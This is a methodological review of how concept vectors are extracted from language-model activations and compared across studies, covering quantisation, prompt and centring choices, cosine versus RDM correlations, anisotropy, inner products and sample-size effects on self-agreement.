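# Comparing Concept Vectors Across Experiments: Extraction, Prompts, Sampling and Quantisation as Confounds

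## What a concept vector is and how two studies of one can disagree

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a concept, such as fear, refusal or bread. They compute it from example texts, then use it to measure how strongly the concept is present while the model processes other text, or to push the model's output towards the concept. The method takes little compute and doesn't change the model's parameters, and several groups have applied it to the same open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their vectors for the same concept often differ, because computing a vector involves many small decisions, most of which can change the result.

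Two 2026 studies disagree widely on how much concept vectors change when a model's weights are rounded from 16 bits to 8, a common way to save memory. Both tested Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, open-weight models with about seven and eight billion parameters. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) found almost no change. The cosine similarity between 8-bit and 16-bit vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.989 and 0.998 across the four models tested. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) found a large change. Jeong ranked the distances between the vectors at each precision and correlated the two rankings, which gives 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.215 for Mistral and 0.527 for Llama.

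Bhandari and Wade studied sentiment and the length of a model's reasoning, while Jeong studied twenty emotions. The difference in concepts could explain the gap between their results, but so could several differences in method. In one study, every version of a model processed the same pairs of texts, while in the other each version wrote its own stories. The studies also subtracted different reference texts and reported different statistics.

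### From text to vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers and use 4,096 numbers per activation. Each layer adds its output to the activation, and this running total is called the residual stream, which is where most concept vectors come from. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a probability for every possible next token.

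A concept vector is usually computed as a difference of means, which is the mean activation on texts with the concept minus the mean activation on texts without it. For example, an invented model might have activations with only two numbers, the first high for emotional text and the second high for unpleasant text. Two frightening texts give (3, 2) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 3). Two neutral texts give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with mean (0, 0). The vector for fear is then (4, 3). If the contrast texts are joyful instead, with activations (4, −2) and (4, −4) and mean (4, −3), the vector for fear becomes (0, 6). The cosine between the two vectors is (4·0 + 3·6)/(5·6) = 0.6, even though the model and the frightening texts are the same.

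In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) assign each direction to a pair of concepts, such as hardiness against helplessness, rather than to a single concept. They built 1,036 such pairs. A paper that reports "the fear vector" without saying what fear was contrasted with gives only half of the vector's definition.

Probing measures a concept by projecting a new activation onto its vector. Steering adds a multiple of the vector while the model runs, replacing the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α the strength. The same α can make a much larger relative change in one model than in another, because activation lengths differ. Bhandari and Wade measured the average length of the residual stream at the layer where they steered and found 9.4 in Llama 3.1 8B, 10.4 in Mistral 7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. A vector of length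 10 is about as long as the activation in Llama but under 4 per cent of its length in Qwen. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore scale each vector to length 1 and then multiply it by the layer's typical activation length, so that α = 0.5 adds a vector half that length in any model.

The model can either read the example texts or write them. Jeong (2026) compared the two methods in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, the predecessor of his study of shared geometry. In comprehension-based extraction, the model reads existing texts. Jeong used three passages per emotion and took the activation at the last token. In generation-based extraction, the model writes the texts. Jeong prompted it for ten stories per emotion and took the activation halfway through each one.

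An experimenter can give identical texts to two models, or to two versions of one model, if the models only read them. If each model writes its own stories, a change to the model may alter both the stories and the activations they produce. Jeong notes that generation also mixes how a model represents an emotion with how well it writes about one. A base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, may ignore the request for a sad story.

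Quantisation rounds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute its activations. In its simplest form, INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −127 to 127, with one scale shared by a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5, each step is about 0.0039, and a weight of 0.0437 is rounded to 11 steps, or 0.0433. Four bits allow only sixteen values. With evenly spaced steps, the same weight would become 0.071. The 4-bit format NF4 reduces such errors by spacing its values more closely where weights are most common. Each error is small, but every layer computes with slightly wrong weights, and the errors in its output carry into the next layer.

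### The choices in a pipeline

A pipeline is the full set of choices that leads from a model and a concept to a vector. Two pipelines from the AI company Anthropic show how much these choices can vary. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. To finish, they ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in the resulting activations, and removed those directions from the vectors.

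In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) needed vectors for arbitrary words. For each word, he gave the model a single prompt, "Tell me about" followed by the word, took the activation at the token just before the reply, and subtracted the mean activation for other words. Both methods produce concept vectors in the ordinary sense of the term.

The table lists the choices in the order a researcher makes them. The last one affects only the number a comparison yields, not the vector.

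| Choice | Settings in use |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and precision | Bhandari and Wade: four models, each at 16 bits, INT8 and NF4 |
| 2. Prompts and texts | Lindsey: one short prompt per word. Sofroniew and colleagues: 1,200 stories per emotion |
| 3. Decoding, the rule for picking each next token when the model writes | Jeong, first paper: always the most probable token. Alternative: a random draw from the model's probabilities |
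| 4. Layer | Jeong, first paper: the middle layer. Sofroniew and colleagues: about two-thirds of the way through. Jeong, second paper, main pipeline: the layer where the emotions lie furthest apart |
| 5. Token position | Lindsey: the token before the reply. Scherbakov and colleagues: the mean over all story tokens after the first 50 |
| 6. Formula | Difference of means, or the direction in which the activations vary most |
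| 7. Centring, the subtraction of a reference activation | Jeong, first paper: the mean over neutral stories. Sofroniew and colleagues: the mean over all emotions |
| 8. Normalisation | Scale to length 1, or keep the original length |
| 9. Measure of comparison | Cosine between vectors, or rank correlation between tables of distances |

The choice of reference mean can change how similar two concepts look, as the invented model shows. With the neutral mean as reference, the vectors for fear and joy are (4, 3) and (4, −3), and their cosine is 0.28. They look mildly alike because both kinds of text are emotional. With the mean over the two emotions, (4, 0), as reference, the vectors are (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the cosine is −1. Two concepts centred on their own mean always come out as exact opposites. With twenty concepts, centring on their mean still pushes the cosines towards negative values,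 but much less strongly. Jeong, who subtracted neutral stories, found no pair of opposite emotions with a negative cosine in any small model; happy and sad reached 0.322 at best. His possible explanations are that the models lack the capacity to organise emotions by pleasantness, or that their activations all lie in a narrow cone. The choice of reference probably contributed too.

A confound is a second difference between two experiments that could explain a result attributed to the first difference. Any line of the table can supply one. In that same paper, Jeong compared models of different sizes and saw no consistent effect of size on how well the emotion vectors separate. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better than Mistral, with 7 billion. But his second paper explains that he ran his two largest models at INT8, because he didn't have enough graphics memory, and the smaller ones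 at 16 bits. (Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes, and the graphics card named in the first paper had 12.) Each comparison of a large model with a small one therefore also compared two precisions, so we can't tell from the figures whether size or precision mattered.

With only two settings for each of the first eight choices, there are 256 possible pipelines, and a description such as "we extracted emotion vectors from generated stories" fits many of them.

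### Three claims that a comparison can serve

How much a confound matters depends on what the comparison is meant to establish. The most direct claim is that two pipelines find the same direction in one model. The cosine between the two vectors tests this claim if their coordinates mean the same thing, which in practice requires the same model and layer. A quantised copy counts as the same model for this purpose because rounding the weights does not reorder the coordinates, so Bhandari and Wade could compare each 8-bit vector with its 16-bit counterpart coordinate by coordinate.

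That comparison is not defined across different models. An activation has 1,536 numbers in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. One can instead test whether two models arrange concepts alike, for instance whether both place "afraid" nearer to "nervous" than to "proud". One computes the distance between every pair of concept vectors within each model, which gives a table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and then correlates the two models' tables. Jeong did this for 21 emotions (210 pairs), with one comprehension-based pipeline throughout, and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 among the instruction-tuned models of five families.

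An RDM doesn't record which way the vectors point. If the same rotation turned every vector in a model by 90 degrees, each would have cosine 0 with its original, but the distances in the RDM would not change. Jeong also used RDMs to compare precisions, although he could have computed cosines there because he had two versions of one model. His 0.215 therefore describes how a set of concepts is arranged, while 0.989 describes the direction of single vectors, and neither number can be converted into the other.

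Someone who wants to control a model may care only whether two vectors have the same effect on behaviour, not about their direction or arrangement. Vectors that point in quite different directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a mathematical reason in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a vector *v* to the activation at a small strength α changes the model's output scores by roughly α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how much each score changes with each number in the activation. If some direction *u* has *Ju* = 0, then *v* and *v* + *u* produce the same output to a first approximation, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Behaviour alone therefore cannot single out one of these vectors as the model's direction for the concept.

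In the accompanying experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed two vectors for each of five traits in two models. Both vectors came from the same 50 pairs of prompts, one by difference of means and the other as the direction of greatest variance. The cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to +0.32. Automatic classifiers then scored texts steered with each vector. The average scores differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, though two of the ten comparisons exceeded the threshold of 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath had set for a negligible difference.

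These small differences are evidence that two vectors are equivalent only if each vector shifts the scores well away from those of unsteered text, because two vectors that had no effect would also give equal scores. This concern applies especially to the sentiment vectors in Llama, which have a cosine of −0.54. Reversing a vector roughly reverses its effect, so two vectors that point largely away from each other should not easily push sentiment in the same direction.

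Work on prompt formats supports a more modest version of the point. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares vectors extracted from the same datasets with different types of prompt. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, and no type steered systematically better than the others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also compares prompt types on individual samples. Steering largely worked well on the same datasets whichever prompt type was used, with many correlations between types above 0.8. Across individual samples the correlations were far more mixed, and steering results for vectors from prompts with five worked examples correlated negatively with those for many of the other types. Two vectors can therefore have similar effects on average but act differently on a particular prompt.

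## Choosing a measure of agreement between concept vectors

Cosine similarity suits a claim that concept vectors point in the same direction, a rank correlation between representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) suits a claim that two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, and a comparison of the steered texts suits a claim that vectors have the same effect. These measures can give very different results for the same vectors, so a high value on one doesn't support a claim that needs another.

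### Cosine similarity within one model and layer

The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, (*u*·*v*)/(|*u*||*v*|). It compares only their directions. Vectors with a similarity near 1 can still be separated by a sizeable angle. A similarity of 0.998 corresponds to 3.6 degrees, 0.989 to 8.5 degrees and 0.95 to 18.2 degrees.

When two vectors for the same concept have a lower cosine, it helps to report the cosine between vectors for different concepts as a baseline. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, but concept vectors from the same model can be much more similar than that. In his first study, Jeong found that the vectors for different emotions had an average cosine between 0.36 and 0.67, depending on the model and the extraction method. If two pipelines yield vectors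 for fear with a cosine of 0.5, these may therefore be no closer to each other than either is to the vector for joy.

Both vectors should come from the same layer. Activations at layers 12 and 20 of a model have the same number of entries, so one can compute a cosine between vectors from the two layers, but a given entry need not play the same role in both. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that comparing vectors from two points in a network requires an explicit map from one space to the other. They also warn against treating a probe as a steering vector. A probe is a list of weights used to predict a concept from an activation. If one axis of the activation space is stretched, a steering vector computed as a difference of means grows along that axis, but the probe's weight on it must shrink to keep the predictions the same. The cosine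 between the probe and the steering vector therefore depends on the scale of the axes.

Some papers also report a cosine that describes a single vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* computes the activation difference for each pair of texts, then averages the cosines between these differences and the final steering vector to measure how well the vector fits its own examples. This average changes if the same texts are paired differently, even though the vector stays the same, so it isn't comparable between studies with different pairings.

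### Rank correlation between RDMs

To compare two RDMs, we first compute the cosine between every pair of centred concept vectors in each model. We list only the entries above the diagonal of each table, because those below repeat them, and use the same order for both models. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the ranks of the entries in the two lists. With *n* concepts, each list has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 entries, so the 21 emotion categories in Jeong's second study gave 210.

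A small change in direction can produce a large change in ρ. Take three vectors in a plane, at angles of 0, 4 and 10 degrees. Their separations are 4 (first and second), 6 (second and third) and 10 (first and third). If the middle vector moves by 3 degrees, to 7, the separations become 7, 3 and 10. The cosine between its old and new directions is 0.9986, and the other two vectors haven't moved at all. But the ranks of the separations have gone from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 1, 3. With rank differences *d* of 1, 1 and 0 over *m* = 3 entries, Spearman's formula gives

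ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*(*m*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

The example shows what can happen, but it happens more easily in a plane than in a high-dimensional space. Any turn within a plane moves a vector closer to some neighbours and further from others. In 4,096 dimensions, a random error is almost perpendicular to every other concept vector. If rounding turned each vector by 8.5 degrees in an independent random direction, every cosine would shrink by about 2 per cent and also change at random by around 0.003. That random change is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.093 among the cosines between emotions in Jeong's comprehension-based vectors for Mistral 7B Instruct, so their order would hardly change.

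The different measures are therefore unlikely to explain on their own why Bhandari and Wade found so little change at 8 bits and Jeong found so much. Either the errors lined up with the differences between emotions, or the vectors moved much further in Jeong's experiment than in Bhandari and Wade's.

### Testing a correlation between RDMs

The 210 entries of an RDM are not independent, because each emotion vector enters 20 of them. One odd passage about guilt, for instance, shifts 20 entries together. The usual p-value for a correlation assumes independent observations, so it can be far too small here. For this reason, Jeong declines to give a p-value for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, whose RDMs correlate at 0.813, although his figure for the pair still shows p = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹.

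The Mantel test, a type of permutation test, doesn't require that assumption. It shuffles the concept labels of one RDM, moving rows and columns together, so that "afraid" in one model might line up with "proud" in the other, and then recomputes ρ. It repeats this several thousand times and counts how many shuffles give a ρ at least as high as the real one. If *k* of *N* shuffles do, then p = (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1). Because whole rows and columns move together, the shuffled tables keep the original dependence between entries, which shuffling the 210 entries one by one would destroy. The test needs a fair number of concepts. Three concepts have only six orderings, so the p-value can't meaningfully fall below 1/6.

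A small p-value from this test shows only that the two arrangements are related. Two models whose arrangements share only the division between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could easily produce one. Jeong describes RDMs that correlate at 0.74 to 0.92 as nearly identical. Supporting that description would require knowing how high ρ is when the same pipeline runs twice on one model with different texts, which a permutation test does not measure.

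### Anisotropy and the case of Gemma-3 1B

A low correlation may also mean that one of the RDMs contains little information. Jeong attributes one such case to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point the same way whatever the text. He measures it as the average cosine between the activations for twenty short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." At the layers he used, it ranged from 0.491 in Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. This Gemma model's RDM correlates at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the eleven other models, and at 0.190 with that of its own instruction-tuned version.

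High anisotropy could cause this by making the differences between activations small relative to their length. Two activations of equal length with cosine *c* differ by √(2(1 − *c*)) times that length. For *c* = 0.491, the difference is about as long as the activations. For *c* = 0.997, it is under 8 per cent of their length. Concept vectors consist of such differences, so in Gemma they come from the small remainder after the common part cancels. Rounding errors and accidents of wording that would be minor in Mistral can dominate that remainder. Jeong concludes that Gemma's RDM is mostly noise, and that its low correlations are not evidence that it represents emotions in an unusual way.

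His data don't entirely fit this account. He describes an immature representation as one with high anisotropy and a flat RDM, whose entries differ little from one another, and he gives Gemma base as the example. But the entries in Gemma base's RDM have a standard deviation of 0.333, the largest of the twelve models. This may be because a single strong direction still dominated the vectors after centring, which would push their cosines towards 1 and −1.

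The number format may also have contributed. Jeong ran the model in fp16, a 16-bit format with a limited range, and the calculations gave invalid values from about layer 12 onwards. He took the vectors from layer 9, where values were still valid, but he says he can't fully separate the effect of the format from a real property of the model. Repeating the experiment in 32 bits, or in bf16, a 16-bit format with a wider range, would help separate the two.

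Anisotropy also complicated the steering results in Jeong's first study. He measured how far steering shifted activations along the vector for an emotion. For "happy", the shift was 16 in the base Llama 3.2 3B and 7,591 in the base Gemma-3 1B. He attributed most such differences to anisotropy and tried dividing each shift by 1 minus the model's anisotropy. For the instruction-tuned Gemma, this meant dividing by 0.012, which made an already large shift about 83 times as large. But he had also scaled each steering vector by the length of the model's activations, so a model with long activations would show large shifts whatever its anisotropy.

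### Why rescaling an RDM cannot help

Jeong first tried to correct the RDMs themselves. He subtracted (1 − the model's anisotropy) from each entry and divided the result by the standard deviation of the entries. He then noticed that this could not change any of his correlations.

The proof is short. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ be the entries of one RDM and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ those of the other, with means *x̄* and *ȳ*. Replace each *x*ᵢ with (*x*ᵢ − *a*)/*b* and each *y*ᵢ with (*y*ᵢ − *c*)/*d*, where *b* and *d* are positive. The mean of the new *x* values is (*x̄* − *a*)/*b*, so each deviation from the mean becomes (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)/*b*, and *a* has dropped out. In the same way, each deviation of *y* becomes (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)/*d*. Pearson's correlation is

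r = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²).

The rescaling divides the numerator by *bd* and the two sums under the root by *b*² and *d*². The denominator is therefore also divided by *bd*, and r stays the same. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, and subtracting a constant or dividing by a positive number doesn't change ranks, so ρ stays the same too. A non-linear change that preserves the order of the entries, such as converting cosine distances into angles, can change r but not ρ.

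Correcting concept vectors before computing their cosines can change which concepts look most similar. Suppose three concepts have the vectors A = (10, 1, 0), B = (3, 1, 0) and C = (10, 0, 1), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. A has a cosine of 0.975 with B and 0.990 with C, so it looks closer to C. After the first coordinate is removed, A has a cosine of 1 with B and 0 with C.

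The correction is to find the directions in which activations vary most and subtract each vector's component along them. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with neutral transcripts for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jeong mentions such a method but didn't apply it, so his study doesn't show whether it would recover an arrangement of emotions in Gemma base. The correction also requires choosing how many directions to remove, and a removed direction may carry part of the concept.

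Jeong recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds about 0.95 in either model. His data give little support for that threshold. None of his twelve models has an anisotropy between 0.854 and 0.982, so any threshold in that gap would sort them the same way. The two models above the gap are both versions of Gemma-3 1B, the smallest model in the study, so anisotropy, size and family vary together. The instruction-tuned version has an anisotropy of 0.982, yet its RDM correlates at 0.527 to 0.625 with those of the five other instruction-tuned models. A strict cut-off at 0.95 would therefore discard an RDM that evidently contains information. When anisotropy is that high, it is better to recompute the RDM from other texts and check whether the result is similar.

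### Cosine depends on the choice of inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that training gives no reason to prefer it. In its last step, a language model combines a vector λ for the context with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary, giving each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). If one multiplies every γ by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the inverse transpose of *A*, the products λ·γ stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer either set of vectors.

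The angles, however, can change greatly. Suppose two concepts correspond to the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) among the word vectors, with a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. If we divide the first coordinate of every word vector by 10 and multiply the first coordinate of every context vector by 10, the model makes the same predictions, but the two directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

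Park and colleagues propose a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently, such as language (English or French) and gender (male or female), are perpendicular. They compute it as *u*ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹*v*, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This gives less weight to directions in which the word vectors vary a lot, as dividing by 10 did in the example. Requiring these concepts to be perpendicular doesn't determine a unique inner product, because it leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them.

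Later papers that take up the idea include *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *When Language Representations Interact* (2026). The second adopts it because correlations in the data can distort ordinary angles. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, objects that the right angles Park and colleagues report appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. The objection has some merit, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

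The causal inner product applies to word vectors at the model's output, whereas most concept vectors come from the middle layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines an inner product on activations. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates one for each model and layer from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. The angles between activations deviated systematically from 90 degrees under the ordinary dot product, but centred close to 90 degrees under the new inner product. This shift is largely expected, because the new inner product is constructed to even out the spread of activations across directions. The more informative result is that the most similar pairs were still mostly related in meaning.

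How far the original argument applies to the middle layers depends on which changes of coordinates preserve the model's output. Yao and colleagues work through the case of attention, where a model matches "query" vectors against "key" vectors to decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to compensate leaves the output unchanged, so the cosine between two query vectors is partly arbitrary. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject cosines there. Llama and Mistral models also divide each activation by its overall size before a layer uses it. Unlike a rotation, an uneven stretch of the residual stream changes that size, so the residual stream in these models can't be stretched freely the way the word vectors can.

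A cosine in the residual stream is therefore less arbitrary than one between word vectors, but it can still mislead, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.98 may differ in the direction that most affects later layers. One check is to recompute the cosine with an inner product estimated from activations, using the same estimate for both vectors. The inner product can also matter when extracting the vectors. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference of means doesn't require one, but finding the direction of greatest variance does, because stretching an axis changes which direction varies most.

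Some claims about concept vectors don't depend on angles. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, cites a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

### Agreement in behaviour

Equal effects are not evidence that two vectors point in the same direction, because adding a direction that leaves the output unchanged produces a different vector with the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies of it, produces the same outputs for every prompt and strength, and they argue that steering vectors are not identifiable.

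Their proof covers only steering weak enough for the output scores to change in proportion to its strength. It also requires a direction that has no effect on any prompt. How the output responds to an activation varies from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions by running 200 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B. The activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the layer, and they counted the rest as inert. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 200 dimensions, so they would have counted at least 95 per cent of the space as inert in any model of that width. They acknowledge that they didn't verify whether the inert directions leave the output unchanged.

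Venkatesh and Kurapath's steering experiments are more direct. They added random perpendicular directions to each vector and compared classifier scores for the resulting texts. With ten random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, under their threshold of 0.2. But with 50 random directions, the average exceeded that threshold for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. On one set of prompts, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to the classifiers.

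The model's own output scores for the next token changed considerably. In Qwen, steering with the formality vector shifted them by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the vector with a random one moved the scores further. The shift from adding the perpendicular direction was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large. But a random vector lies about √2 lengths from the original, while the altered vector lies one length away. If all directions had equal influence, the ratio would be about 0.71, and the values for Qwen range from 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments show that different vectors can get similar scores from a classifier, but not that they leave the model's predictions unchanged.

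A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two effects are equal, because a small sample can produce one even when the effects differ. An equivalence test is better suited to that claim. The researcher sets a margin in advance and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) used such tests to compare two ways of making a model's output less toxic. One adds a difference of means at every layer, and the other, called CHaRS, can push different tokens in different directions. The margins were 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and served as a check on fluency. The methods were equivalent in all eight tests, on two models at two strengths.

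The outcome of such a comparison can depend on the steering strength and on the classifier. Stronger steering removes more toxicity but reduces fluency, so Makarov also compares methods at the strengths where they reach the same toxicity. A modified version of CHaRS, which routes each token more selectively, beat the difference of means on Granite-3.1-2B when scored with three classifiers, but on Gemma-2-2B with only two of them.

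The same variant shows that similar directions can have different effects. On the prompts that Makarov steered, its average push differed from the difference of means by only 17 to 22 per cent. But at the highest strength, it left 37 to 39 per cent less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma and 51 to 61 per cent less on Granite, according to the main classifier. Part of this gain may come from how its push varies between tokens, which an average hides, but Makarov didn't isolate how much.

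## Sampling settings and how well a pipeline agrees with itself

Running a pipeline twice on one model, with a fresh sample of texts each time, gives two somewhat different vectors. Their similarity is the pipeline's self-agreement. Researchers need this number before they compare pipelines, because it sets the highest agreement they can expect. If the vectors from two runs of one pipeline have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the same similarity to another pipeline's vector is no evidence that the pipelines differ.

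*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measured self-agreement for emotion vectors in a speech model. It used recordings from ten speakers and computed each vector twice, once from each half of the speakers. The two anger vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The surprise vector was thus nearly as close to anger as a second anger vector was, though 0.60 alone would look like moderate similarity. For happiness the corresponding figures were 0.60 and 0.59. Sadness was much more distinct, with a self-agreement 0.58 above its cosine with the nearest other emotion. These margins also separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't.

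### How self-agreement grows with the number of texts

Let *v* be the vector a pipeline would give with unlimited texts, and let *S* be its squared length. A vector computed from *n* texts on each side of the contrast is *v* + *e*, where *e* is a random error. With one text per side, the expected squared length of *e* is *N*, the noise variance summed over all coordinates. Averaging over *n* independent texts per side reduces it to *N*/*n*.

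A second, independent run gives *v* + *f*. The dot product of the two vectors is

(*v* + *e*)·(*v* + *f*) = *S* + *v*·*f* + *e*·*v* + *e*·*f*.

The last three terms average zero. They are also usually small if the errors spread over many dimensions, because random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular. Each vector has an expected squared length of *S* + *N*/*n*. The expected cosine is therefore approximately

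r = *S*/(*S* + *N*/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of texts needed for a chosen self-agreement *r*: *n* = (*N*/*S*) · *r*/(1 − *r*). Raising *r* from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about twice as many texts, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about five times as many.

In their story study, Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors from two independent samples of eight stories per pole (the concept or its opposite). The median cosine between the two vectors was 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. A middle value of 0.43 gives *N*/*S* = 8 × 0.57/0.43, or about 10.6. A self-agreement of 0.95 would then require 10.6 × 19, or about 200 stories per pole. The table compares the formula's predictions with the study's other measurements.

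| Stories per pole | How the stories were drawn | Predicted from 0.43 at 8 stories | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Each pole separately | 0.92 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | In matched pairs | 0.96 | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | In matched pairs | 0.98 | 0.994–0.995 |

The prediction for 128 stories is accurate, but those for 250 and 500 are too low, probably because the way the stories were drawn changed. Scherbakov and colleagues generated the stories in pairs, with the same premise, language and genre for both poles. When both stories of a pair are sampled, whatever they share cancels in the difference of means. When each pole is sampled separately, one sample may contain more Russian diaries or German news reports than the other, and that imbalance ends up in the vector.

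*N* is therefore smaller for matched pairs. The agreement at 250 pairs implies an *N*/*S* of about 2.8. With that value, the formula predicts an agreement of 0.994 at 500 pairs, consistent with the measurement. It also predicts that about 53 matched pairs would reach 0.95, compared with 200 stories per pole when the stories are drawn separately. Matching the texts appears to have removed about three-quarters of the noise.

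Self-agreement also depends on the concept. In all three models that Scherbakov and colleagues tested, contrasts between leadership styles converged quickly, while truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5 per cent. Concepts converged more slowly when the texts for their two poles used similar words, which fits the formula, since similar texts should give a small *S*. The concepts converged in much the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96, so a pilot in one model can show which concepts will need more texts in another. If a study reports only one self-agreement figure for a whole set of concepts, readers can't tell whether some of the vectors are mostly noise.

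The formula also implies that vectors from few texts are too long. Their expected squared length is *S* + *N*/*n*, so with *N*/*S* = 10.6 a vector from eight texts per side is about 1.5 times as long as *v*. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that activation differences did shrink as the researchers added examples, while steering improved. So if a study steers with vectors at their original length, changing the number of texts also changes the steering strength.

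### Why a noisy vector can still classify well

The eight-story vectors separated new stories well despite their low self-agreement. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen story with the concept scores higher than one with its opposite, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93 with eight stories per pole and 0.985 to 0.997 with 128.

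The same noise model explains how both results can hold. The cosine between one estimate and *v* is √r, or 0.66 for r = 0.43, because only one of the two vectors contains an error. The average score gap between the two poles on new stories is *v*·(*v* + *e*), which is still about *S* because the error is nearly perpendicular to *v*. The error makes individual scores more variable but doesn't consistently favour one pole, so two vectors with different errors can both classify well.

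*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) split 941 users into two halves and fitted a direction to each to predict which of two responses people prefer. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.372, but their scores for new pairs of responses correlated at 0.92. On the second half's data, the first half's direction was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate than the second half's own. The directions probably differ mainly along dimensions where the inputs vary little, which hardly affects the scores. High accuracy on new texts is therefore good evidence that a vector is useful for classification, but not that another sample would give the same direction.

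### Correcting a comparison for noise

Suppose two pipelines have true vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ with cosine *c*, and self-agreements r₁ and r₂. If their errors are independent, the expected dot product of the two estimates is *v*₁·*v*₂ = *c*√(*S*₁*S*₂). The noise lengthens the first estimate from √*S*₁ to √(*S*₁ + *N*₁/*n*₁), which equals √(*S*₁/r₁), and it lengthens the second in the same way. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

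observed cosine ≈ *c* · √(r₁r₂).

Dividing the observed cosine by √(r₁r₂) gives an estimate of *c*. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation. For example, if two pipelines have self-agreements of 0.43 and 0.92 and their vectors have a cosine of 0.50, the corrected cosine is 0.50/0.63, or about 0.80. In the speech model, if the vector for surprise had the same self-agreement as the one for anger, the true cosine between them would be about 0.60/0.65 = 0.92.

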